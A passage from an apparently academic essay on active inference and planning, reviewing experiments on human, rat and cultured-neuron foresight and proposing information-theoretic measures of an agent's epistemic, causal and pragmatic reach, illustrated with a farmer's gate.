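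For the same reason, an agent should not treat its own choice as evidence about the world. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) compares this to a statistician who draws random samples from her own model. The samples reflect what she already believes, so she would not use them to update the model. If the student signs up for the trip because it is part of her plan, her funding is no more likely to be secure.

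### When a prediction makes itself true

Some predictions help cause what they predict. Parr and Friston argue that we would have no reason to shop for ingredients unless we believed we would end up eating dinner. The belief leads to shopping, and shopping makes dinner possible. The optimistic distortion in their model with latent future outcomes works the same way. Believing that one will win the gamble does not make a win more likely, because nothing the agent does after placing the bet changes the odds.

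An agent can't choose between self-fulfilling predictions on accuracy alone. Suppose a student will study for an exam if she expects to pass, which gives her a 90% chance of passing. If she expects to fail, she won't study and will have a 90% chance of failing. Both predictions are equally likely to be right, so an agent that only wanted to predict its future correctly would have no reason to choose the first. An agent with a separate preference for passing can compare the two policies and study.

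The student's confidence also has to depend on her studying. If she becomes certain that she will pass whatever she does, the prediction gives her no reason to study. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a forum post written under Richard Ngo's mentorship, includes this dependence by defining a goal as a strong expectation of an event that the agent must act to bring about. "I will be well fed" qualifies, but "if I don't eat, I will get hungry" does not. The definition leaves out how much the action helps. A gambler who confidently expects to win must place a bet to do so, but that bet has only an even chance of paying off.

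The post also describes how an agent can protect a prediction without achieving anything. Someone who thinks of themselves as successful might apply to a prestigious university to confirm it. But a rejection would count against their view of themselves, so they may decide that its courses aren't very interesting and apply somewhere easier. They can keep predicting that they are successful because they have changed what would count as success. This is harder with a goal as specific as a degree from that university.

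## What experiments on humans, animals and neurons show

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated agents, which can show that a method works but not that any living thing uses it. Experiments on people, rats and cultured neurons can test three separate claims: that living agents look ahead, value information, and encode goals as predictions. There is good evidence that people and rats look ahead, and some evidence that people value information. The third claim is much harder to test because a model that encodes goals as predictions usually makes the same choices as one that encodes them as rewards.

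### How far ahead people look in games and puzzles

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) measured how far ahead people look in a game where two players each try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a forward-search model to each player's moves. The model rates positions by counting simple patterns of pieces, extends the most promising line of play first, and drops branches that look poor. It also sometimes misses a pattern, as people do.

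The model predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to in games between 40 people, far better than chance. It did worse without the tree search. The squares it searched also correlated (0.54) with the squares that ten players looked at while deciding.

A depth of four to six moves, counting both sides, fit most players best. This probably overstates how much they planned in detail, because the model's later moves are vaguer than its first few and it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. Players' own reports and some earlier studies gave lower numbers. Estimates for chess vary even more. Classical studies found that top players look ahead 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average, but another study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8.

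After five sessions of practice, 30 people planned about one move further ahead, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Extra time to think also led people to search further, but they played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns.

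People seem to look less far ahead in games they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played unfamiliar board games against each other, each game only once. A model that looked one step ahead predicted their 9,892 moves better than one that looked about five steps ahead, typically giving the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did. The deeper model also evaluated positions more expertly, so depth may not explain the whole difference. Towards the end of a game, deeper versions predicted moves about as well.

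In another experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and judged who would probably win, without playing it. The model that best matched their judgments simulated about six complete games, choosing each move by looking only one step ahead. If people do something similar, they can foresee how a game might end without planning the moves that lead there.

People also seem to adjust how far they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), 65 people solved up to 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle required a path that collected every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by heading for the nearest gem each time, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. Eluchans and colleagues compared people's first attempts with eight planners that differed only in how many gems ahead they planned.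 At each level of difficulty, the planner with the minimum depth required matched people most often. But when the planners could also make random errors, which improved the fit, a planner that adapted its depth to the difficulty did no better than one that always planned eight gems ahead.

Eluchans and colleagues consider successor representations, the tables of expected future visits that Rangarajan and Rao used, an unlikely explanation for these results. They reason that an agent has to learn such a table from experience, and their participants never saw the same map twice. This argument does not apply to familiar places, where people have had time to learn such a table.

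One result fits less well with the idea that people adapt their planning to the problem. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making in old age* found that older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger ones. Neither group changed how far ahead it planned when moves became less reliable, even though this makes distant predictions less certain.

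### Subgoals in the Tower of Hanoi

In the standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves three disks between three rods, one at a time, and may not put a disk on a smaller one. The 27 possible arrangements form three clusters, with a single move linking each pair of clusters. In an earlier experiment, people solved a problem with two shortest solutions, each six moves long. One crosses between clusters once and the other twice. People chose the solution with one crossing 72% of the time, whereas a planner that only counted moves would have no preference.

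*Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* (Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo, 2016) explains this preference by adding subgoals to planning as inference. The model gives each arrangement a prior probability of being a useful subgoal, which is higher if many short routes connect it to other arrangements. Arrangements next to a link between clusters get lower probabilities than most of those inside a cluster. The model samples subgoals, builds routes through them, and chooses what to do by a vote among the successful routes.

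The model preferred the same solution as people did. Its preference grew with each round of voting and reached 72% after the fourth, so the exact match depends on when the voting stops. Donnarumma and colleagues attach little importance to the number.

They also simulated a common mistake. People often avoid taking a disk off the target rod, even when it is necessary. The model has similar trouble if it chooses subgoals by how much they look like the goal, just as the agent in the hairpin corridor stayed in cell 1 because it was close to cell 10.

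The experiment suggests that people divide a problem into parts, but it doesn't show that they do so by sampling subgoals. If Rangarajan and Rao's planner grouped the arrangements into the same three clusters, it would also go straight to the neighbouring cluster that contains the goal, so the 72% figure alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two models.

### Brain activity that runs ahead of a rat

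The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains "place cells" that each fire when an animal is in a particular location. While a rat moves, activity sweeps through these cells 6 to 12 times a second, from cells for its current location to cells for places ahead. These "theta sweeps" could help a rat plan, but rats usually face their goal and walk towards it, so it is hard to tell whether the sweeps represent the path to the goal or just the space in front of the rat.

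*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a maze of movable platforms to distinguish the direction of the goal from the directions of the rat's movement and head. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring ones rise, then steps onto one of them, so it often has to take an indirect route. In 137,651 sweeps from five rats, sweep direction followed the remembered goal more closely than it followed the rat's movement or head direction. When the researchers moved the goal, the sweeps shifted towards the new location.

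The sweeps also pointed towards the goal more consistently before correct choices than before mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the rat's distance from the goal. But their direction did not predict which way the rat would go next. The sweeps therefore seem more like a representation of the goal's direction than a search through possible routes. The evidence is correlational, since nobody altered the sweeps to see whether the rats' choices got worse.

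Other recordings give mixed results. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that brief sequences of hippocampal activity differ depending on where an animal is about to go, even before it leaves its starting point. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples without Place Field Accumulation or Goal-Oriented Theta Sequences* found that rats quickly represented a new goal during ripples, which are short bursts of activity, but did not find the goal-directed theta sequences that Yu and colleagues describe.

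When place cells represent a location ahead of an animal, it isn't always somewhere the animal wants to go. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which rats received mild shocks at one end of a track. On later runs, the rats would stop before the shock zone and turn back. Just before they turned, their place cells represented the path into the zone. A planner that predicts the result of a policy and then rejects that policy could produce this pattern. But if the activity were a prediction that the rats act to fulfil, they should have walked into the shock zone.

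Animals may not need this activity for every journey. According to *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, they can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus.

### Do people value information?

Psychologists often study planning with the two-step task. A player first chooses between two options. Each option leads to one of two second stages with 70% probability and to the other with 30% probability. At the second stage, the player chooses again and either wins or doesn't. The chances of winning drift, so rechecking an option that used to be poor can be useful.

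The task can distinguish planning from habit. Suppose a player's first choice leads to the less likely stage, and they win there. A player who repeats successful actions will make the same first choice again. A player who plans will switch, because the other option leads to that stage more often.

Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalysed four datasets from 278 people. They compared active inference with the standard reinforcement learning model, which mixes planning with habit and gives no bonus for information. The table shows their estimates of how many people in each dataset were better described by active inference models. AIC and BIC are two common ways of penalising a model for its complexity.

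| Dataset | People | Better described by active inference (AIC) | Better described by active inference (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86% | 82% |
| Spaceship | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
| Shock, two conditions | 36 | 50% and 41% | 66% and 65% |

Active inference clearly did better on the two smallest datasets, where the instructions used a story to explain every part of the task. On the other datasets, the result depended on the penalty.

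About half of the participants chose as if they valued information, but this may not be why active inference fitted better. Its advantage was greatest among people who planned most, and was only weakly related to how much weight people gave to information. The active inference models also learned whole probability distributions, whereas the reinforcement learning model learned single estimates, which Gijsen and colleagues think contributed to the better fit. Even for people who seemed to value information most, the active inference model explored less than they did.

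The study also doesn't test the kind of closed-loop planning used in sophisticated inference. To score a first choice, the active inference model added up the scores of both options at each second stage, as if the player might take either. The planning part of the reinforcement learning model used only the better option's score.

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave people a more direct chance to trade apples for information. Twenty-five participants collected apples over 120 trials while the researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG. A safe path always gave six apples. A risky path gave 9.6 on average in one context and 2.4 in the other, and the context changed at random. On some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to find out the context before choosing.

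Participants nearly always paid to ask the ranger when they could, and active inference fitted their choices better than basic reinforcement learning models. But asking was also the best way to get apples. Someone who knew the odds and asked could take the risky path in the good context and the safe one in the bad, averaging 6.8 apples after paying. Without asking, both paths averaged six. A reward-maximising planner would therefore ask too, just as it would visit the cue in the T-maze.

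A better test has to separate information from reward. According to Gijsen and colleagues, Horvath and colleagues did this by hiding the reward on some trials, and found that people were sensitive to information gain as active inference measures it. But simpler models can also include a bonus for information, for example by adding a fixed amount to the value of the option a person has tried least. Evidence that people value information therefore doesn't show that they minimise expected free energy.

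### Are goals encoded as predictions?

Pezzulo and colleagues claim that the value of an outcome to the brain is the logarithm of its prior probability, so the brain needs no separate representation of value. This claim is hard to test from choices alone. In the model that Gijsen and colleagues fitted, a typical agent might have a preference of 0.88 for winning and 0.12 for not winning. The logarithms of these numbers differ by 2, so the agent would make the same choices if we replaced the preferences with a reward of 2 for winning and 0 for not winning, and kept everything else the same.

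Zhang and colleagues note that, by the complete class theorem, some set of prior beliefs can account for any pattern of choices. They see this as a strength because it lets researchers describe each person by their priors. But it also means that a good fit is not evidence that the person's brain contains those priors. To provide such evidence, the model has to predict new choices with the same priors.

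Brain recordings have not yet isolated a goal in the form of a prediction, though they could help. When Zhang and colleagues' participants chose between the paths, expected free energy and reward value alone both correlated with activity in the same part of the frontal cortex, so the result doesn't show that the brain calculates the combined score. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability in Humans* applied both active inference and reinforcement learning to people's choices. A link between dopamine and the variability of choices would fit either theory, since both can include a parameter for randomness.

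One version of the theory, in which people learn preferences by counting outcomes, makes the distinctive prediction that an outcome should become more attractive just because it happens more often. To test this, researchers could vary how often people receive two equally rewarding outcomes and later let them choose between the two. If preferences are fixed instead, this experiment could not distinguish preferences from rewards.

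### The neurons that learned to play Pong

In the 2022 experiment that Friston and colleagues later simulated, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected neurons growing in a dish to a game of Pong. Electrodes gave the cells information about the game, and the cells' activity controlled the paddle. After a miss, the researchers either stimulated the cells with unpredictable noise or restarted the game unpredictably. The cells learned to move the paddle to the ball, although they received no reward.

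The free energy principle predicts that neurons will organise themselves to avoid unpredictable input, which is why the researchers used noise as feedback. In separate work on cultured neurons, researchers predicted changes in activity and connection strength by assuming that the cells minimise variational free energy. This result supports the theory's account of learning, but it doesn't show whether the cells compare possible futures, because variational free energy concerns present observations.

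Kagan and colleagues called the behaviour "sentient", and some scientists objected. Friston and colleagues, who include Kagan, reply that they don't mean feeling or awareness, only that the cultures act on a model that includes the consequences of their actions. Playing Pong does not establish even this narrower claim, because reinforcement learning programs that Friston and colleagues would class as merely reactive had learned the game years earlier. A culture might also improve without a model of consequences, if noise disrupted the connections that were active before a miss while predictable input left the others unchanged.

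The experiment shows even less about distant goals, because the ball comes back within moments and the cultures only have to avoid the noise that follows a miss. Friston and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the cultures may be sentient by the researchers' definition but are probably not intentional, meaning that they do not work towards a chosen end state. In a test of longer planning, the cells would have to accept some noise now to avoid more later.

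### From a minute to several years

None of these experiments involved an outcome months or years away. The gem puzzles had a time limit of 60 seconds, and the two-step task allowed looking ahead by at most one further choice. In a New York University press release republished by Medical Xpress (2023), Wei Ji Ma, a researcher on the four-in-a-row study, calls it "crucial" to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life.

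Laboratory tasks measure planning depth in steps, and a step can be any length. If the student plans her degree in year-long steps, she needs to look only four steps ahead, well within the range of the four-in-a-row players. The Tower of Hanoi results make it plausible that people divide long problems in this way. But board-game players know the rules and can see the whole board, whereas the student has to work out which steps exist and what they lead to, and she gets only one attempt.

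Researchers could test the theory over several years by asking students each term how likely they think they are to graduate and how much they want to, and recording whether they stay. If forecasts and preferences are separate, bad marks should lower students' forecasts without necessarily weakening their wish to graduate. The researchers could then check whether a model fitted to data from the first year predicts who leaves in the third.

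## Three measures of reach: foresight, concern and influence

A first-year student can predict next week's timetable fairly well, but not the job market in ten years. She may want a career that lasts forty years, and the course she chooses this term may still affect her income long after she has forgotten it. Her foresight, concern and influence therefore extend different distances into the future. Attempts to describe how far living things in general extend into the future have often drawn a single boundary around all three.

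### The cognitive light cone

In physics, an event's light cone contains every point in space and time that a signal from the event could reach without travelling faster than light, and every point from which such a signal could have reached the event. The biologist Michael Levin applies this idea to minds in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019). He plots time on one axis, combines the three dimensions of space on the other, and draws a boundary around the events that a system "can measure, model, and try to affect". This boundary is the system's cognitive light cone. It extends into the past as far as the system remembers and into the future as far as it anticipates.

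A tick has a very small cone, with little memory and hardly any anticipation. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin thinks it can't be made to care about something two weeks in the future or several miles away. Humans can remember things for up to about a hundred years, anticipate events decades ahead, and sometimes try to change things on a planetary scale. Levin calls the scheme "semi-quantitative" and offers these cases as illustrations rather than measurements.

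Levin also applies the idea to cancer. Cells in healthy tissue exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions, and together they maintain a body for up to a century. A cancer cell that loses these connections goes back to behaving like a single-celled organism and may kill its host within a year. In Levin's terms, its time horizon has shrunk from decades to a year or less.

Experiments support the electrical part of this account. Changing the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles made their pigment cells spread like a cancer, and an opposite change prevented human cancer genes from producing tumours. However, this does not show that healthy tissue has decades of foresight. Cells could maintain an organ for a lifetime by making corrections moment by moment, as a thermostat does over thirty years of use.

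The 2019 paper describes the cone in more than one way, since it also says that the scale of a system's goals defines its boundaries. In Levin's later *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), distances in the diagram show the size of the goals an agent can represent and work towards, not how far it can sense or act. Watching a distant star through a telescope would extend at least part of a person's boundary if the cone measured sensing, but under the 2022 definition it matters only if it changes what the person is trying to achieve.

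In the later paper, a person's boundary can also change within a day. Someone who wants to be healthier might lock the fridge in the evening and hide the keys, because they expect that at midnight they will care less about their long-term health.

Shreesha and Levin (2024) measured a boundary of this kind in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*. They simulated embryos in which 900 cells on a 30-by-30 grid had to rearrange themselves into a smiling face. A cell in the wrong place was "stressed" and tried to move, but cells already in the right place blocked its way. In some embryos, a stressed cell could pass its stress on to these neighbours, which then let it through.

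Shreesha and Levin compared one embryo with stress sharing and one without. At the first stage of development, a cell could affect another cell up to 30 squares away in the embryo with sharing, and up to five squares away in the one without. This influence lasted until stage 85 with sharing and stage 10 without it. They also call the distance a "radius of concern", but they measured only influence, and a moving cell displaces the cells in its path whether or not their fate matters to it.

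### Caring about what is out of reach

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an agent's care light cone, which contains the states it cares about, from its physical light cone, which contains the states it could reach under the laws of physics. An agent can care about states too distant in space or time for it to interact with, and can also reach states it does not care about. Only the physical cone is bound by limits like those in relativity. The paper's main example of a very large care cone is the Bodhisattva of Mahāyāna Buddhism, who accepts responsibility for all sentient beings throughout space and time.

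Their account leaves it unclear what caring requires. They say an agent can care about things beyond its reach, but they also describe concern in practical terms, as being willing and able to spend energy on monitoring and controlling something. Someone who hopes that humanity will survive for another million years cares in the first sense, but not in the practical sense unless the hope changes what they do.

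The physical cone is also broader than influence. In four years the student will be four years older, so that state lies within her physical cone, but she has no choice about it. To measure influence, we have to compare what would happen if she acted in different ways.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, recombine several of these ideas in their cognitive light cone, which covers an agent's goals, memory, prediction and problem-solving. The cone still represents the size of the goals an agent can pursue, from a bacterium tracking the local concentration of sugar to a person trying to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. But they describe it as having many dimensions, which need not increase together. This makes the cone a more flexible description, but an agent no longer has a single boundary that we could measure.

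### Temporal thickness

In active inference, an agent's extension in time is called temporal thickness. Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, define it as how far into the future and the past an agent can project its own course of action and the consequences. This is close to the planning horizon. They distinguish it from temporal stability, which is how slowly the states at a given level of the model change. The student's belief that she lives in a particular country may be very stable, staying the same for decades. Her plan for the next four years is thick because it projects what she might do and the consequences.

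In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) use thickness to divide what Levin treats as a continuum. They reserve the fuller sense of agency for systems that can minimise expected free energy as well as variational free energy. By this standard, people can have goals, but the weather and evolution cannot.

The thickness criterion is better at showing whether a system plans than at measuring its reach. Thickness is a property of the agent's model, which can extend far into the future and still be wrong about most of it. For example, a person may have a detailed fifty-year plan that depends on a company that will close next year.

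### What present evidence says about the future

None of these accounts gives separate formulas for foresight, concern and influence, so the three measures below are working definitions. They use existing quantities from information theory and active inference, but researchers have not agreed on these definitions or names.

Suppose a farmer's gate is either open or shut, and each hour there is a 5% chance that a walker switches it. Over a long period the gate is open half the time, so someone who has not looked at it should give even odds that it is open.

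Epistemic reach is the mutual information between the agent's present evidence, e, and the state k steps ahead, written s with the subscript k:

I(e; sₖ) = H(sₖ) − H(sₖ given e)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, measured here in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and equals 0.69 of the natural-log units used for free energy. Before the farmer looks, his uncertainty about the gate's position in an hour's time is 1 bit. If he sees that it is shut, he can be 95% sure that it will be shut in an hour, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.29 bits. Looking therefore reduces his uncertainty by 0.71 bits.

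The information fades because the walkers keep moving the gate. After k hours, the probability that the gate is in the same position as now is

(1 + 0.9ᵏ) / 2

which is 0.67 after ten hours and 0.503 after fifty. The value of the farmer's look falls to 0.09 bits and then to 0.00002.

Worse evidence shortens reach. If the farmer sees the gate through fog and is right only 80% of the time, looking gives him 0.22 bits of information about the next hour instead of 0.71.

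*Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* proposes a related measure, the critical time, which is how long a system takes to return to its long-run pattern of behaviour. After that, its starting point no longer matters. The gate's long-run pattern is even odds, and its divergence from that pattern after one, ten and fifty hours is again 0.71, 0.09 and 0.00002 bits.

The paper links a long critical time with behaviour that looks like the pursuit of long-term plans. But the present can also leave a lasting trace on something that doesn't plan, such as initials carved into a rock, which can last for centuries. Such a trace makes the future easier to predict, but it doesn't show that anything is predicting it.

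### What actions can change

Causal reach is the most that an agent's actions can change the state k steps ahead. We can measure it with empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe as a general guide for agents with no specific goal. They argue that a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-status chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank all have more options, and that empowerment captures what these advantages have in common.

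The calculation treats the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a message by choosing its actions, and someone who sees only the later state tries to work out which actions it chose. Empowerment is the largest amount of information the agent could send in this way:

empowerment = max I(a; sₖ)

where a is the agent's sequence of actions and the maximum is over all the probabilities with which it might choose them.

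If actions always work, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can choose between. In the corridor of ten cells, an agent starting in cell 1 can be in any of two cells after one step, four after three steps and ten after nine, so its empowerment is 1, 2 and 3.3 bits respectively. It stops growing beyond nine steps because the corridor has no more cells.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the formula uses a maximum instead of assuming the agent acts at random. Suppose the farmer's gate has a keypad with 100 buttons, 99 that open it and one that shuts it. Pressing a button at random would nearly always open the gate, so the choice of button would convey only 0.08 bits. But the farmer has complete control over the gate, and the maximum gives the correct answer of 1 bit.

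The maximum also means that empowerment measures what an agent could do. For example, a farmer who never touches his gate has as much causal reach as one who shuts it every evening. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that the action probabilities that give the maximum differ from those of the agent's actual behaviour.

Klyubin and colleagues measure only the influence an agent could later perceive with its own sensors. By that standard, a farmer who shuts a gate and then moves abroad has had no influence on the gate. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) measures the effect on the future state itself. Causal reach does the same, because an action can have effects the agent never finds out about.

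Now suppose the farmer can leave the gate open or shut, and the walkers then move it as before. The table shows how much he can learn about the gate's later position by looking at it now, and how much he can affect that position by setting the gate at different times.

| Hours ahead | Chance that the gate has the same position as now | Looking now (bits) | Setting the gate now (bits) | Setting the gate one hour beforehand (bits) |
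|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.503 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.71 |

The columns for looking at the gate now and setting it now are identical because the walkers erase the farmer's information and the effects of his action at the same rate. But if he can come back at hour 49, he has as much influence over hour 50 as he now has over the next hour. His causal reach therefore depends on when he will be able to act as well as on how long the effects of an action last.

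The farmer's influence may also depend on what he can see when he comes back. Many electric gates have a remote control with a single button, which opens a shut gate and shuts an open one. If he has to decide now when he will press the button, his influence over the gate at hour 50 is only 0.00002 bits, even if he schedules a press for hour 49, because he has almost no idea whether that press will open the gate or shut it. If he can look first and press only when necessary, his influence is 0.71 bits.

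The original form of empowerment is open-loop, so it would give the first answer. Klyubin and colleagues mention that a version with feedback is possible but harder to calculate. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop form and counts influence over the whole course of events, which is about 36 bits over fifty hours for the electric gate. For causal reach, we also let actions respond to observations, but we count only the influence on the state at step k.

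### Holding a preference and acting on it

Pragmatic reach has two readings, which correspond to the two senses of care in Doctor and colleagues' paper. An agent *holds* a preference about step k if its prior preference for that step favours some states over others. The preference is *effective* if it changes what the agent does now. We can test this by replacing the preference with a uniform distribution over states and checking whether the probabilities of the agent's present actions change.

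Suppose some sheep will pass a gate at a certain hour, and the farmer has a preference of 0.9 for the gate being shut then and no preference about any other hour. If this is his only chance to set the gate, he can compare the expected free energy of leaving it shut with that of leaving it open, and convert the two values into probabilities with a softmax. If he had no preference about that hour either, he would shut the gate with probability 0.5.

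| When the sheep pass | Preference for a shut gate at that hour | Probability that he shuts the gate now |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 hour | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| In 10 hours | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| In 50 hours | 0.9 | 0.503 |

The farmer holds the same preference in every row, but it has almost no effect on his behaviour when the sheep are fifty hours away.

How far an effective preference reaches also depends on how the agent makes decisions. If we raise the precision of his choice to 16, the probability in the last row rises from 0.503 to 0.55. An agent that always took the best option would shut the gate however small the difference in score, so its preference would remain effective at any distance. But when the difference is tiny, even a slight inconvenience, such as walking across a muddy field, would be enough to stop the agent.

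The result also depends on which present actions we consider. If the farmer knows he can come back at hour 49, his preference about hour 50 gives him no reason to touch the gate now. But the preference might still affect what he does now by leading him to set an alarm.

### What the measures leave out

A light cone in physics has a sharp edge because no signal can travel faster than light. The farmer's information and influence fade but never reach zero, so his reach has an edge only if we choose a cut-off. If we ignore anything below 0.1 bits, looking at the gate gives him information about the next nine hours. A cut-off of 0.01 bits extends this to 20 hours, and 0.001 bits extends it to 31 hours. Any claim that one agent sees or acts further ahead than another should therefore state the cut-off or compare the whole curves.

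Using the same cut-off for everything can also exclude what matters most, because bits measure uncertainty, not importance. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a flood will destroy the farm next month. Even a perfectly reliable forecast would give the farmer only 0.011 bits on average, because the farmer is already nearly certain that the flood won't happen. Checking the gate gives more than sixty times as much information. Causal reach has a similar limitation, because a switch that turns on a lamp and a switch that opens a dam both give the agent 1 bit of influence. It also doesn't measure whether the agent would want any of the outcomes it could bring about.

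The formulas also use the true probabilities, but an agent has to rely on its model. Suppose the farmer thinks the chance of someone moving the gate is 1% per hour when it is really 5%. According to his model, looking at the gate gives him 0.56 bits of information about its position ten hours later, but the true value is 0.09. He predicts with 91% confidence that the gate will be in the same position, but this happens only 67% of the time. Scored by the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, his forecasts are on average 0.22 bits worse than even odds. His evidence contains some information about the future, but he would predict better if he ignored it. A stricter measure of epistemic reach would score the agent's actual forecasts.

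The same mistake affects his actions. If the sheep pass in fifty hours, overestimating how long the gate will stay shut raises the probability that he shuts it now from 0.503 to 0.69. His preference has more effect on what he does, but he has no more influence over the gate.

An agent can also be wrong about what it can change. Klyubin and colleagues distinguish "objective" empowerment, calculated from the actual state of the world, from a "subjective" version that uses only what the agent could know from its own sensors. Causal reach is objective, so if the farmer has forgotten that his remote control still works, the gate remains within his causal reach even though he would not think of using the remote.

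All three measures leave out space, which is one axis of Levin's diagram. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a honey bee, which can navigate to distant places but may not look far ahead in time. If we measured only hours, we would miss most of what is impressive about the bee. We could calculate each measure for every place, but the result would be a map instead of a single distance.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* deals with part of this problem by having the researcher choose which features of the future state to count. The measured influence then depends on that choice. For example, the farmer has 0.71 bits of influence over whether his gate is shut in an hour, and none over whether it will be raining.

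## Whether foresight, concern and influence can come apart

An astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead but can't change it, so her epistemic reach extends further than her causal reach. In a planning model, the eclipse would be a part of the latent state with the same transition matrix for every action. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for the agent's decision and for what it values. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to a variable, that variable has the same probability distribution under every policy.

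The prediction can still be useful. A total eclipse is visible only from a narrow strip of the Earth, so the astronomer can book a hotel there. Everitt and colleagues prove that learning about a variable can improve a decision only if it helps to predict something that the agent values and the decision can affect. The eclipse meets this condition because the astronomer can choose where to stand, even though she can't control the moon.

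### Influence that the agent does not foresee

Suppose a gardener plants a willow close to a drain, and fifteen years later its roots block the pipe. Her model of the garden includes shade and the view but not drains. Pezzulo and colleagues distinguish an agent's generative model from the "generative process", the part of the real world that produces the agent's observations. Causal reach depends on the real world, so hers includes the pipe. If planting the willow always blocks the pipe and not planting it never does, she has 1 bit of influence over the pipe's state fifteen years later.

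Pezzulo and Levin mention the more extreme case of a single cell. It directly affects its surroundings over a few millimetres and milliseconds, but these effects can build up into much wider ones.

Whether the gardener lacks foresight depends on how we measure it. A plumber who knew only that she had planted the willow could predict the blocked pipe, so her evidence contains that information even though she can't use it. In general, if an agent remembers an action, its evidence carries at least as much information about the future as the action does, by the definition of mutual information. The gardener's influence therefore exceeds her foresight only on the stricter measure, which scores the forecasts she actually makes.

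Actions an agent has not yet taken are different, because its present evidence does not include them. A regulator can keep something on target for years by correcting each disturbance as it arrives. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, simulate a simple case in which a one-kilogram block sliding on a frictionless surface has to stop at a target position.

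They compare two controllers. The first is a standard engineering design. It estimates the block's position and velocity, using its own commands as an input, and then calculates the best force from those estimates. It stops the block at the target from any starting point. But when an outside force missing from its model starts to push the block, its estimates go wrong and the block drifts away.

The second controller uses active inference. Its model contains an imaginary spring that pulls the block towards the target and an imaginary damper that slows it down, and it acts to make its sensations match what the spring and damper would produce. It compensates for the unknown force without predicting it. Baltieri and Buckley show that in linear models like this one the mechanism is equivalent to integral control, which adds up past errors. As *Predictive Coding* (2021) explains, the sum keeps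 growing while an error lasts, until the correction is strong enough to bring the system back.

Engineers can add integral control to other designs, so the comparison does not show that only active inference can do this. But it does show that influence can last much longer than any forecast. The regulator also needs no preference about the distant future, because it only ever responds to the present error.

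### Caring about something already settled

People also seem to want things that no action could bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives three examples: wanting pi to be a rational number, wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour whatever one does. These cases are hard to reconcile with the most widely held theory of desire, according to which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways one believes will bring it about. The theory's defenders can reply that such attitudes are only wishes, or that people have the disposition but sensibly don't act on it.

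Other philosophers accept that an agent can have desires it cannot act on. Galen Strawson imagines creatures that can feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act, and argues that they would still want what would please them. *Whimsical Desires* argues that a desire no action could satisfy can be serious when it comes from concern for others. For example, someone whose sister is in surgery on another continent can seriously want the operation to succeed.

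Active inference can represent these attitudes whichever name we give them, because a designer can assign a preference to any outcome in the model. The formula for choosing a policy then shows what the preference does. Suppose that, according to the agent's model, an outcome has the same probability under every policy. The part of G that concerns this outcome compares that probability with the preference. Neither changes with the policy, so this part is a constant, K. If R is the rest of the score, each policy π has

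G(π) = K + R(π)

The softmax gives the policy a probability of

e^(−K − R(π)) / sum of e^(−K − R) over all policies

Every term, above and below the line, contains the factor e^(−K). It cancels, which leaves

e^(−R(π)) / sum of e^(−R) over all policies

The preference no longer affects the choice, however strong it is. Changing the precision doesn't alter this, because it multiplies K by the same number for every policy.

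For example, a scientist has applied for a grant. The committee met yesterday, and she gives herself a 30% chance. This evening she can go to a concert (preference 0.7) or stay at home (preference 0.3).

| Preference for getting the grant | G for the concert | G for staying at home | Probability of staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
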